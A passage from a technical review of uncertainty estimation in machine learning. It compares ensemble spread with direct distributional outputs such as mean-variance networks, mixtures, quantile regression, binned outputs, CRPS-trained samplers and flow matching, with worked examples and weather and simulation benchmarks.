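Selecting structures with a fixed threshold on the spread depends on the size of the spread, not just the ranking. *MP-ALOE* (2025) selected structures for calculation when the standard deviation of the committee's energy predictions exceeded 100 millielectronvolts per atom, roughly the typical error of an existing model. If the spread were five times too small, the threshold would miss many structures with errors well above 100 millielectronvolts per atom. *AiiDA-TrainsPot* (2025) instead fits a line relating disagreement to true error, so that a threshold on disagreement corresponds to an actual error.

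**Penalising unfamiliar states.** In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from recorded data without trying out its actions in the real world. Some methods first learn a simulator from the data, and the policy may then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which is to replace the reward r(s, a) for action a in state s with

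r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is the model's uncertainty and λ is a constant. Suppose one action promises a reward of 10 with a disagreement of 1, and another promises 12 with a disagreement of 4. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 9 and 8, so the policy prefers the more familiar action. If every disagreement were ten times smaller, λ = 10 would give the same result.

This is a reasonable use of disagreement. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties on a simulated hopping robot and found that the ensemble's variance followed the simulator's true error most closely. But the size of the spread still matters for choosing λ, and *UNIQ* (2026) warns that its scale depends on the task. A single λ also can't correct a discrepancy that changes during a simulation, like the one Singh found between one step and 368. The theory behind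 MOPO, one of the original methods, also requires more than a ranking. As Singh reads it, the penalty should be at least as large as the simulator's error at each step.

**Flagging cases for review.** A hospital or newsroom may have people check only a tenth of a classifier's decisions. Ensemble disagreement can help choose which ones, but it may be much worse than a simpler signal, the entropy of the average prediction. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated classifier ensembles with 3 to 50 members and ranked cases by each measure. Ranking by disagreement caught fewer errors in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

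When members differ only slightly, disagreement is roughly

½ p(1 − p)v,

where p is the average probability and v is the variance of the members' log-odds. Suppose one case has p = 0.5 and v = 0.09, and another has p = 0.9 and v = 0.81. Their disagreements are about 0.011 and 0.036, so the second case goes to the front of the queue. But if the average probabilities are calibrated, the classifier is wrong half the time on the first and only a tenth of the time on the second.

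More members give a clearer measure of disagreement, but in Bernardino and Aparicio's model this doesn't make it more useful. Some of their cases come from a shifted group on which the members vary more. They prove that knowing which group a case belongs to can change its probability of error by at most

0.23(τ₁² − τ₀²) / (Ms²).

Here M is the number of members, τ₁ and τ₀ are the standard deviations of the members' individual deviations in the shifted and ordinary groups, and s is the standard deviation of the ambiguity that all members share. For τ₁ = 0.9, τ₀ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the limit is 0.22 with three members and 0.013 with fifty, because averaging removes most of the individual deviations and the errors they cause. These results come from simulations with simple normal distributions, not from trained networks, and the proof applies to classifiers that average log-odds.

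An ensemble of point predictors has no entropy to rank cases by. The closest equivalent is a signal that needs no extra computation, such as the predicted flow. Anyone who wants to use spread to order a review queue should compare it with such a signal.

A safety margin depends on how large the error is likely to be, which a ranking doesn't show. For example, a flow forecast in the top tenth by spread might have a spread of 10 cubic metres per second, which would give a 95% interval of about ±20. If the ratio of error to spread is 4.3, as it was in the Canadian catchments, the interval should be nearly ±90, even assuming normal errors. A ranking also can't show whether the predictions at the safe end of the list are safe enough. It may correctly put one forecast ahead of another when both are too uncertain to act on, or when neither needs checking.

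Forecasters can use past errors to turn a ranking into an error margin, either with a fitted multiplier like Singh's or with conformal correction. Both methods need outcomes from conditions similar to those in which people will use the forecast. A record flood is a hard case because, by definition, no earlier flood reached that level.

### Disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Many users rely on disagreement to detect inputs unlike the training data. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this use of disagreement with five image classifiers that recognise 200 kinds of object. They mixed photographs like the training data with images from nine other collections, including plants and animals, textures, and medical images.

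Each method's score is the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so chance is 50%. Averaged over the nine collections, disagreement among five networks scored 83.5%, worse than the 86.0% for the entropy of a single network's prediction. The gap was larger on the plants and animals, where disagreement scored 82.0% and entropy scored 89.6%.

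Part of the reason is that an unfamiliar image often makes every network spread its probability over many classes, and networks that all do this disagree little, like the two that gave even odds to cat and dog. One exception was a collection of images that researchers had picked because a network was confidently wrong about them. On that collection, disagreement was the best of the measures based on the networks' probabilities.

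Ensembles were still better detectors than single networks. The average of the five networks' entropies scored 88.1%, close to the 88.2% for the entropy of their averaged prediction. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each network makes its own detection mistakes and that averaging cancels some of them, so the ensemble helps even though its disagreement is a poor signal.

The result doesn't hold for all data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on records of intensive-care patients and tested whether they could detect newborns. Disagreement scored 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for a measure based on the probability of the most likely class. This is one ensemble on one task, but it suggests testing the signal on the data at hand.

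Classifiers output probabilities, which can express uncertainty even when the ensemble members agree. Point predictors output only a value, so when they agree on a wrong answer, nothing in their outputs signals the error. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found such agreement in networks that process linked data, such as readings from connected sensors. The members learned very similar functions and continued to agree when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) reports a more favourable result for models of turbulent flow. Outside the training data, the ensemble's uncertainty followed the trend of the true uncertainty better than most of the alternatives, but it was too small at the edge of the data, where an early warning would be most useful.

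Detecting an unfamiliar input is also a different task from predicting an error. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal detector depends only on how common an input is in the training data and in the unfamiliar data, not on how hard the prediction is. A network may predict well on a new kind of input if the same rule applies, and badly on a familiar kind if the rule is hard to learn.

### Does disagreement equal the error rate?

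If disagreement matched the error rate, it would measure the size of the error as well as rank it, and nobody would need labels to check a classifier on new data. Several researchers have found that two separately trained networks disagree on test data at a rate close to their error rate. This follows mathematically if the ensemble is calibrated in a certain sense. For example, suppose 70% of an ensemble's members vote for cat and 30% for dog on each image in a group, and 70% of those images are cats and the rest are dogs. A random member is then wrong 42% of the time, and two random members disagree 42% of the time.

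Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tested whether the calibration holds where it is needed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on a mixture that included shrunken ImageNet photographs. Calibration got worse on both sets as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the mixture. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement remained a good way to rank the images by expected error.

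Their measure of disagreement is the chance that two predictions drawn from the ensemble's average probabilities differ. For ordinary ensembles, this includes each member's own uncertainty as well as the differences between members. That makes it closer to total uncertainty than to the disagreement in Xia and Bouganis's test, and weaker evidence about the differences between members alone.

Even with the straight line, a fixed correction for estimating the error rate has to come from labelled examples, and calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee calibration on shifted ones. Kirsch and Gal note that anyone with labels for the new data could use them to measure the error directly.

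## Ways to estimate the predictive distribution directly

Besides correcting a spread after training, a forecaster can train the network to output a predictive distribution from the start. This requires a proper scoring rule as the loss and an output that can describe a distribution. The methods differ mainly in which distributions their outputs can describe, and this difference matters most in the tail.

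### A mean and a variance

The simplest method adds a variance output to a network that predicts the mean. Nix and Weigend did this in the mid-1990s in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*. They gave the variance output its own hidden units, which received both the inputs and the features that the network had learned for the mean.

The loss is the normal NLL from the 2017 recipe. Write m for the mean output, v for the variance output, and μ and σ² for the true average and variance at some input. Averaged over the possible outcomes, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

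½ log v + (σ² + (m − μ)²) / (2v).

The best m is μ for any v. The best v is σ² + (m − μ)², as the earlier example of a shared bias showed, and this equals σ² when m = μ. Neither result assumes that the outcomes are normal, so with enough data and a flexible network, this loss finds the right mean and variance for outcomes with any distribution. But the forecast is always a normal distribution, with normal tails, however much training data there is.

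The learned variance v also includes the squared error of the predicted mean, so Nix and Weigend could use it to find where a network fitted badly. In measurements of a laser's intensity, the only noise was a known rounding error, so a learned variance above the level expected from rounding indicated a bad fit.

The same property can stop the mean from improving during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean output m is (m − y)/v, where y is the outcome and v is the variance output. Suppose the typical error is 1 in an easy region and 10 in a hard one, and the variance output has already adapted to 1 and 100. The gradient is then 1 in the easy region and 0.1 in the hard one, so training mostly improves the predictions that are already good. With squared error, the gradients would be 1 and 10.

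Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of only 0.01. Networks trained with squared error fitted the wave in about 100,000 updates. Networks trained with the normal NLL still missed part of the wave after 10 million updates and gave that part a high variance. The correct curve does minimize the NLL, but the missed part had so little weight in the loss that training almost ignored it. In another task, predicting how a sliding object would move, the network gave a high variance to the most important points, which recorded the physical interactions it needed to learn.

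Nix and Weigend had warned of this problem and avoided it by training in three phases:

1. Train only the mean, on half of the data, with squared error.
2. Freeze the mean, and train the variance output on the squared errors in the other half. Errors on the first half would be too small, because the network has already fitted those points.
3. Divide the data again at random, and train the whole network on the full NLL.

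Seitzer and colleagues instead multiply each example's loss by v^β, treating v^β as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient for the mean becomes (m − y)/v^(1−β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, which makes the gradient 1 in both regions of the example above. The right weighting depends on whether a hard region is noisy or merely difficult, which can't be determined from the loss.

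Estimating a variance is also harder than estimating a mean. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, point out that a single observation gives some information about an unknown mean but none about the variance around it. They therefore never update the mean and variance together, and they fill each training batch with groups of neighbouring points. They also found that the learned variance did not grow outside the range of the training data, so they make it approach a preset value as inputs get farther from the training points. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) recommends training only the mean during a warm-up period and regularising the two outputs separately.

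### How squared error on a sampled prediction removes the variance

The robot model that Singh tested also has a variance output, but its code trains that output with a different loss. The code draws a random prediction from the network's normal distribution and penalises its squared error. Let s be the standard deviation that the network outputs and ε a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sampled prediction is m + sε, and its squared error is

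(m + sε − y)² = (m − y)² + 2(m − y)sε + s²ε².

Since ε averages to 0 and ε² averages to 1, the expected loss for an outcome y is (m − y)² + s². Averaging over the outcomes as well gives

(m − μ)² + σ² + s².

If a network is trained with squared error on samples from its predicted distribution, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation s is 0, however large the true noise σ is. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a network that predicts the correct mean has an expected loss of 200 if it also predicts the correct standard deviation, but 100 if it predicts a standard deviation of zero. Sampling only adds random error to the predicted mean, so training removes it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this problem because it divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so a variance that is too small raises the loss.

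Singh confirmed this on artificial data whose noise was 25 times larger at some inputs than at others. With the code's loss, the learned standard deviation was 22 times too small and did not follow the changes in the noise. With the NLL, which the code also contained but did not use, the learned standard deviation averaged 0.98 times the true value. In the released robot model, it was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step. The model's developers took the low standard deviation as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness, but this loss would push it towards zero in any environment.

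The flaw is easy to miss because the mean still trains normally, but it may be uncommon. Ten of the 13 public code repositories Singh inspected had the same kind of variance output, and only one offered sampled squared error as a way to train it.

### Mixtures and heavy-tailed outputs

The NLL works for any distribution with a formula for its density, so the output can describe something other than a normal distribution. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, proposed a weighted sum of several normal distributions. For a single numerical outcome, the network outputs a weight, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the K components, or 3K numbers in total. The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Bishop wanted to handle problems with several correct answers. For example, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down,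 but the average of the two positions may miss that point.

The imaginary river from the first section is a similar case, because its average flow of 100 never occurs. A mixture can put 90% of its weight near 80 and 10% near 280. If each component has a standard deviation of 5, the average NLL is about 2.9, compared with 5.5 for a single normal distribution with the right mean and variance.

This example also shows a weakness. The imaginary river carries exactly 80 or exactly 280, so narrowing the components would lower the loss without limit. Real outcomes rarely repeat exactly, but a component can shrink around a single training point in the same way. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, notes that training can become unstable when components collapse. Mixture networks can also fail in the opposite way, by merging separate peaks. In *Estimating Regression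 Predictive Distributions with Sample Networks*, Harakeh, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a mixture network on traffic data with several separate peaks, and it described them all with a single normal distribution.

With enough components, a mixture of normal distributions can approximate any density as closely as desired. A wide component with a small weight can approximate a heavy tail over the range of the training data. But beyond that range, the density falls as fast as that of the widest component, so the far tail is still normal.

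A Student t distribution has a truly heavy tail, but it needs a third output, the number of degrees of freedom, to set how heavy. With three degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance from the centre divides the probability of a more extreme outcome by about eight. Under a normal distribution, going from four to eight standard deviations divides it by about 50 billion.

Student t outputs are also less sensitive to outliers during training. For an outcome 100 standard deviations from the mean, the error term in the normal NLL is 5,000, enough to outweigh the error terms of many ordinary examples. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the corresponding term at 100 times the scale is about 16.

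Detlefsen and colleagues treat the variance as uncertain, so their network outputs a distribution over possible variances instead of one variance. Averaging the normal distributions over those variances gives a Student t, whose heavier tails come from the occasional large variance. They intended this for inputs with few training points nearby to determine the variance.

Mixtures can have heavy-tailed components too. *Packet-Level Traffic Modeling with Heavy-Tailed Payload and Inter-Arrival Distributions for Digital Twins* (2025) models the sometimes very long gaps between data packets on a computer network, and learns a separate number of degrees of freedom for each component. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) uses skewed t distributions, whose two tails can differ. It also gives rare extreme outcomes more weight during training, then recalibrates the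 probabilities because the weighting distorts them.

Standard software makes it easy to try different shapes of distribution. The *deepregression* package (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021) offers more than 30 families, and each parameter of the chosen family can have its own network. Minimizing the NLL selects the member of the family that gives the outcomes the highest average log probability. This is the true distribution only if the family contains it. The tail's shape therefore depends partly on which family the forecaster chose, and a network that learns the degrees of freedom has only a few extreme outcomes to learn them from.

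### Quantile regression

Quantile regression avoids choosing a family by estimating quantiles directly. The network has one output for each quantile level, such as 5%, 50% and 95%, and trains on the pinball loss. For a level τ, a predicted quantile q and an outcome y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is at or below q.

At the 95% level, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The network therefore lowers its loss by raising the prediction until outcomes above it are rare.

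To see why it stops at the quantile, suppose the prediction increases by a tiny amount d. For outcomes above it, the loss falls by τd, and for outcomes below it, the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. Let F be the share of outcomes at or below the prediction. The average loss stops falling when the two effects balance:

(1 − τ)F = τ(1 − F), which simplifies to F = τ.

So the best prediction has a share τ of the outcomes at or below it, which is the definition of the quantile. The imaginary river has only two possible flows, so no prediction has exactly 95% of the outcomes at or below it, and the best prediction at the 95% level is the flow where the share jumps past 95%. The average loss at that level is 19 for a prediction of 80, 18 for 100, 9 for 280 and 10 for 300. At the 50% level, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so the best prediction is again the median.

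Two quantiles make a prediction interval, and their two losses combine into a score for it. For an interval from l to u that should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, give the interval score as

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for l and u. A 90% interval has α = 0.1, so each unit of a miss adds 20 to the score. The interval from 70 to 90 in the first section has exactly 90% coverage on the imaginary river but misses every flood. It scores 20 on an ordinary day and 20 + 20 × 190 = 3,820 on a flood day, or 400 on average. An interval from 80 to 280 always scores 200, which is better, even though the interval is ten times wider.

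Quantile regression can represent skewed or multi-peaked distributions, but it gives no information beyond its outermost quantile. If the 95% quantile is 280, the worst 5% of floods might reach 290 or 2,900. Adding a 99.9% quantile helps only if there are enough data, since only about one in 1,000 similar training examples should lie above it. Separately learned quantiles can also cross, with the predicted 95% quantile falling below the 90% quantile, unless the network's design prevents this.

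### Probabilities over bins

Another method divides the range of outcomes into bins and outputs a probability for each. With bins 50 wide, the right output for the imaginary river is 90% for flows from 50 to 100, 10% for flows from 250 to 300, and zero for the rest. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the bin where the outcome fell. This is the logarithmic score from the first section. Dividing each probability by the width of its bin gives an estimate of the density.

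Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes a near miss as much as a distant one, so a network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are related. The histogram Gaussian loss (HL-Gauss) builds this relation into the target by spreading probability over the bins around the outcome. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) credits the method to Imani and White (2018). *Stop Regressing* (2024) tests it in reinforcement learning, on networks that estimate future reward, and suggests that the spreading reduces overfitting.

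The spreading also blurs the distribution the network learns. The best output under this loss is the average of the targets, so the variance of the blur adds to the variance of the outcomes. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 and the blur has a standard deviation of 5, the network learns a standard deviation of about 11.2. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, where people usually keep only the mean of the bins, but a forecaster who wants the distribution needs a narrow blur.

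A histogram can have any shape within its range, but if that range is fixed, it assigns zero probability to outcomes beyond the last bin. Wider bins at the extremes can extend the range with few extra bins. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* predicts the sizes of search trees, which vary by several orders of magnitude, and centres its bins on powers of two.

TabPFN (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*, 2025) uses bins to make predictions from tables. It is a pretrained network that takes a whole table of examples as part of its input and predicts the outcomes for new rows with no further training. Version 2 outputs a probability for each bin, from which users can calculate a mean and a variance (*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*,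 2026). *TabReliBench* (2026) evaluates seven such models that output distributions for numerical outcomes, including four TabPFN versions, from 2 to 3.5.

TabPFN's distributions can also include uncertainty about the relation between input and outcome. The network is pretrained on many artificial tables to predict outcomes it has not seen. If a table has only ten rows, the network can't determine the relation precisely, so it minimizes its loss by predicting a wider distribution. How well this works on a real table depends on how closely the artificial tables resemble it.

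The tails of such models need a separate design choice. *PFNs4BO* (2023), which covers earlier networks of the same type, uses bins that are equally likely under the artificial data and replaces each end bin with half of a normal distribution. The network can learn how much probability to put in each tail, but the tail's shape is always normal. Later processing can also remove the tails. To compare models, *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) converts the bins of TabPFN-2.5 into a smooth curve that ends 5% beyond the range of the training data, so a flood far above the previous record would have zero density.

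A language model's next-token probabilities are the same kind of estimate, trained with the same loss but over tokens instead of bins. Bishop shows that, with enough data and a flexible network, a classifier trained this way outputs the class probabilities. So even a single language model estimates how widely the next token can vary. Every text is a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, so no outcome lies outside the range, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

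### Samplers trained on the CRPS

A network can also represent a distribution by producing random draws from it. The weather model FGN, for example, takes in random numbers, called noise, along with the ordinary input, and each new set of numbers gives a different possible outcome. This is practical for outcomes such as weather maps, which consist of millions of numbers and have far too many possible values to divide into bins.

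These networks often train on the CRPS. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast and y the outcome. The score is

(average of |X − y|) − ½ × (average of |X − X′|).

The first term rewards draws close to the outcome, and the second rewards draws that differ. With M draws x₁, …, x_M, the version called the fair CRPS estimates this as

(1/M) Σ |x_j − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ |x_j − x_k|,

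where the second sum runs over all pairs j and k in both orders. For two draws, this is their average distance from the outcome minus half the distance between them. If the draws are 8 and 12 and the outcome is 15, the score is (7 + 3)/2 − 4/2 = 3. If both draws are 10, it is 5 − 0 = 5. The two pairs have the same average, but the one with some spread scores better.

This formula might seem to reward unlimited spread, because two draws on either side of the outcome score zero however far apart they are. But the network can't arrange for one draw to be low and the other high, because each depends on its own noise. Two draws from a distribution that is too wide often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it. Suppose the noise in the outcomes is normal with a standard deviation of 10 and the forecast has the right mean. The average score then depends on the standard deviation of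 the forecast as follows:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 (a point prediction) | 7.98 |
| 2 (the spread in the earlier worked example) | 7.01 |
| 10 (correct) | 5.64 |
| 20 | 6.56 |

The absolute differences are essential. If the formula used squared differences, the second term would exactly cancel the variance of the draws, and the loss would be the same for every standard deviation. Subtracting the squared term would stop the collapse in the robot model, but the model would still not learn the right variance.

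The average CRPS is lowest for the true distribution because any other forecast scores worse by

∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz,

where F(z) and G(z) are the probabilities of an outcome at or below z under the forecast and in truth. The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so a network trained on it in effect learns every quantile at once.

The CRPS squares the difference between forecast and true cumulative probabilities, so training on it teaches a model little about rare events. Suppose one day in 1,000 brings a flood 1,000 cubic metres per second above any other flow. A forecast that leaves out this flood but is otherwise perfect scores worse on average by only 0.001² × 1,000 = 0.001 cubic metres per second. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning the flood zero probability.

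Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, used this kind of training for a weather model at ECMWF. They explain that earlier machine-learned ensembles mostly consisted of models trained on squared error and tended to have too little spread. Such models also blur their forecasts, because averaging a storm's possible positions smears it faintly over all of them. In AIFS-CRPS, the members share one set of weights, and the noise enters through the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. Training used only four members per example, or two in the higher-resolution version to limit computation, but the trained model can generate any number. A few members are enough for training because the average of the fair CRPS doesn't depend on how many are drawn.

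With the fair version, if all draws but one equal the outcome, the last can take any value without changing the score. For example, draws of 15 and 15,000 score zero when the outcome is 15. Training often uses rounded numbers, which makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore use a blend of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS. Ordinary CRPS divides the sum over pairs by 2M² instead of 2M(M − 1), so the blend gives the draws in the example a score of about 187.

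SampleNet, proposed by Harakeh and colleagues, has no noise input and outputs a whole set of draws at once, for example 100 numbers. Because these draws are not independent, the fair CRPS would reward placing some very low and others very high. Harakeh and colleagues therefore use the ordinary formula, in a form called the energy score that also works for several quantities at once. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of draws, so they compute the loss on random subsets. Some outputs tended to follow outliers in the training data, so they added a penalty that pulls the draws towards a simple shape. The forecast cannot represent an outcome larger than its largest draw.

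For outcomes with many parts, the loss determines whether a model learns how the parts vary together. Greenbury and colleagues note that a CRPS averaged over the parts is a proper score for each part but not for their joint distribution. For example, suppose two forecasts both give each of two neighbouring towns a 10% chance of flooding. They get the same average score even if the towns always flood together in one forecast and flood independently in the other. FGN is also trained on such a score, so any realistic patterns across its maps must come from its design.

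Engression is a general-purpose sampler of the same kind. *Beyond Point Forecasts* groups it with quantile regression. Engression feeds the input and random noise into one network, draws two outcomes for each training example and trains on the energy score. For a single numerical outcome, its loss is the two-draw formula above.

### Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models and flow matching also turn noise into outcomes, but gradually. Training a flow-matching model on an outcome z works as follows:

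1. Draw a random starting point ε from a normal distribution and a random time t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the point (1 − t)ε + tz, which lies on the straight line from the noise to the outcome.
3. Train the network to predict the velocity z − ε from this point, the time and the ordinary input, using squared error.

To make a forecast, a program draws new noise and moves it in small steps along the predicted velocities until time 1. Diffusion models work similarly, by learning to remove noise in stages.

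The network is trained with squared error, but it still reproduces the scatter of the outcomes because it predicts an average velocity at each point along the way, not an average outcome. On the imaginary river, all starting points first head towards the average of 100. As t grows, the position gives more information about the destination, and the paths divide towards 80 and 280. Paths of a single number can't cross, so a perfectly trained model would send the highest 10% of starting points, those above 1.28, to 280 and the rest to 80. A real network can't separate the paths so sharply, so a few samples would probably end up between the two values.

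Flow matching learns how the parts of an outcome vary together, which a CRPS averaged over the parts doesn't reward. But sampling takes more computation: a model that takes 50 steps runs the network 2,500 times to produce 50 samples, whereas a sampler trained on the CRPS runs it 50 times. Greenbury and colleagues point out that the steps also add numerical error. To save computation, developers often generate a compressed version of the outcome and then decode it, which adds further error. Training on the CRPS also takes extra computation, because each training step runs the network once for every draw.

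Samplers make no explicit assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the noise they take as input limits the tail. Most networks are Lipschitz functions, which means their output can change only so much for a given change in the input. If a network's output changes by at most 10 per unit of noise, an outcome 80 above the centre requires a noise value of at least 8, which has a chance of less than one in a quadrillion under a normal distribution. Training can make the network steeper where it has data, but beyond the data the tail is no heavier than a normal one.

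If a generator's input noise is bounded, its outputs are bounded too. *Pareto GAN* (2021) describes a generator trained on very heavy-tailed data with uniform noise as input, and every sample it produced was between −15 and 15.

One remedy is to change the scale of the data. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, replaces each value x before training with

sign(x) · log(1 + |x|),

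and reverses this after sampling. The transformation turns 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, so the network never has to produce a very large number. It turns a power-law tail, in which doubling the threshold always divides the probability by about the same factor, into a much lighter exponential one. Pachebat applies it only to quantities that a diagnostic test identifies as heavy-tailed. Strictly, a network with limited steepness still produces a tail no heavier than a normal one on the new scale. After the reversal, this becomes roughly a lognormal tail, which is far heavier than a normal tail but eventually lighter than a power law. Other methods start from heavy-tailed noise, such as a Student t distribution, which Pachebat says can make training unstable.

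The table compares the methods by what the network outputs, the tail it can represent and the cost of a forecast.

| Method | Output | Assumed shape and tail | Cost of a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Two numbers | Normal | One run |
| Student t | Three numbers | One peak, with a heavy tail | One run |
| Mixture of K normal distributions | 3K numbers | Almost any shape, with a normal far tail | One run, but training can be unstable |
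| Quantile regression | One number per quantile | No assumed shape, and no information beyond the outermost quantile | One run |
| Bins | One probability per bin | Any shape within the range, with a tail set by the end bins | One run |
| SampleNet | A fixed set of draws | No assumed shape, and a tail that ends at the most extreme draw | One run |
| CRPS-trained sampler or engression | One draw per run | No assumed shape, but the noise limits the tail | One run per draw |
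| Diffusion or flow matching | One draw after many steps | No assumed shape, but the noise limits the tail | Many runs per draw |

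## How well direct estimates hold up, including in the tails

With unlimited data and a flexible network, training on a proper scoring rule leads to the true distribution. Real models have limited data and flexibility, so the distributions they learn can be too narrow, too wide or the wrong shape. Weather forecasting is a good place to look for evidence because modellers there have already moved from ensembles of squared-error models to models trained to predict probabilities.

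### Weather and river forecasts

The first machine-learned weather ensembles had too little spread because their members were trained on squared error, which counts a misplaced storm twice. If a forecast puts a storm of strength 10 in the wrong place, the squared error is 100 where it put the storm and another 100 where the storm really was. A forecast with no storm has an error of only 100, so the model learns to smooth storms away as the forecast gets longer, and the ensemble's members vary less than real weather does.

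AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's model trained on the CRPS, keeps realistic detail throughout the forecast. Lang and colleagues compared 50 of its members with the 50 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 15-day forecasts from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS had 5% to 20% better scores, including the CRPS, for most upper-air variables, such as wind speed and temperature. Its scores were worse in the stratosphere, which has little weight in the training loss.

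Outside the tropics, the spread was larger than the error for several variables. Lang and colleagues trace this to the starting conditions, which they took from the physics-based system. ECMWF exaggerates the differences between those starting conditions to give its own ensemble enough spread, and a model with smaller errors probably needs less exaggeration. The new model's rain forecasts were better than the physics-based ensemble's up to about eight days ahead and worse after that, probably because the new model's spread was too small.

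Other probabilistic models have done about as well. GenCast, a diffusion model, had a better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. FourCastNet 3, which was trained on the CRPS, beat ECMWF's ensemble by nearly the same margin on forecasts for 2020. With 50 members, FourCastNet 3's spread was slightly too large for the first day and then too small, but its spread-skill ratio gradually approached 1.

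These results support direct estimation but don't isolate its effect. The newer models differ from the older ones in design as well as in training loss, and they are usually compared with a physics-based ensemble rather than an ensemble of squared-error networks.

In a more direct comparison from hydrology, Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation with Deep Learning for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, found that LSTMs with three kinds of mixture output did better than dropout, which measures disagreement between runs of one network. Gallant and Wilson point to this work, and to a version of engression that Kraft, Stalder and colleagues (2026) built for time series, as methods for estimating the scatter that ensemble spread leaves out. They also suggest distribution outputs as one remedy for the spread they found to be too small.

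### A comparison at matched size and budget

Greenbury and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute ran a more controlled test. They trained networks to imitate four computer simulations: a swirling fluid, rising smoke, two reacting chemicals and a quantum fluid stirred by a laser. Each network had about 80 million parameters and a limit of 94 GPU-hours. Some were samplers trained on the CRPS, and the others used flow matching on a compressed version of the simulation.

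The table covers forecasts of the next four time steps. It gives the spread-skill ratio and the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated and actual coverage of intervals meant to contain 5% to 95% of outcomes.

| Simulated system | Coverage gap, CRPS | Coverage gap, flow matching | Spread-skill ratio, CRPS | Spread-skill ratio, flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 4 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
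| Rising smoke | 12 | 28 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Reacting chemicals | 20 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Quantum fluid | 4 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The CRPS-trained sampler was much better on the smoke and the quantum fluid, and the two were close on the others. This pattern held when the training was repeated with a new random seed or with new training simulations. On the smoke, the sampler's intervals contained too few outcomes even though its spread was slightly larger than its error on average, which shows again that a spread-to-error ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee adequate coverage.

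Flow matching's coverage seems to have been worse than the sampler's mostly because of compression. When Greenbury and colleagues trained it on the full simulation instead, its coverage was about as good as the sampler's. Compressing the smoke data more heavily made its coverage worse. Working on the full data takes much more computation for large problems, and flow matching was already more than 40 times slower than the sampler at forecasting.

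Both methods became overconfident in longer forecasts, where the model builds each prediction on its previous one. Over 100 steps, the sampler's 90% intervals contained from 43% of outcomes (for the chemicals) to 87% (for the swirling fluid). Flow matching's intervals contained 34% to 65%. Part of the shortfall comes from using only ten members. If the members and the outcome are exchangeable, the outcome falls between the lowest and highest member nine times in eleven, or 82% of the time, so an interval that stays within that range can't reach 90% coverage unless the spread is too wide.

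In the same study, Greenbury and colleagues trained one network design with dropout twice, once on the CRPS and once on squared error. The CRPS version had a better CRPS on all four systems, by factors of 1.3 to 14, and better coverage on three. But much of the gain came from smaller errors rather than a better-sized spread. The squared-error version already had respectable spread-skill ratios of 1.05, 0.68, 0.93 and 0.98.

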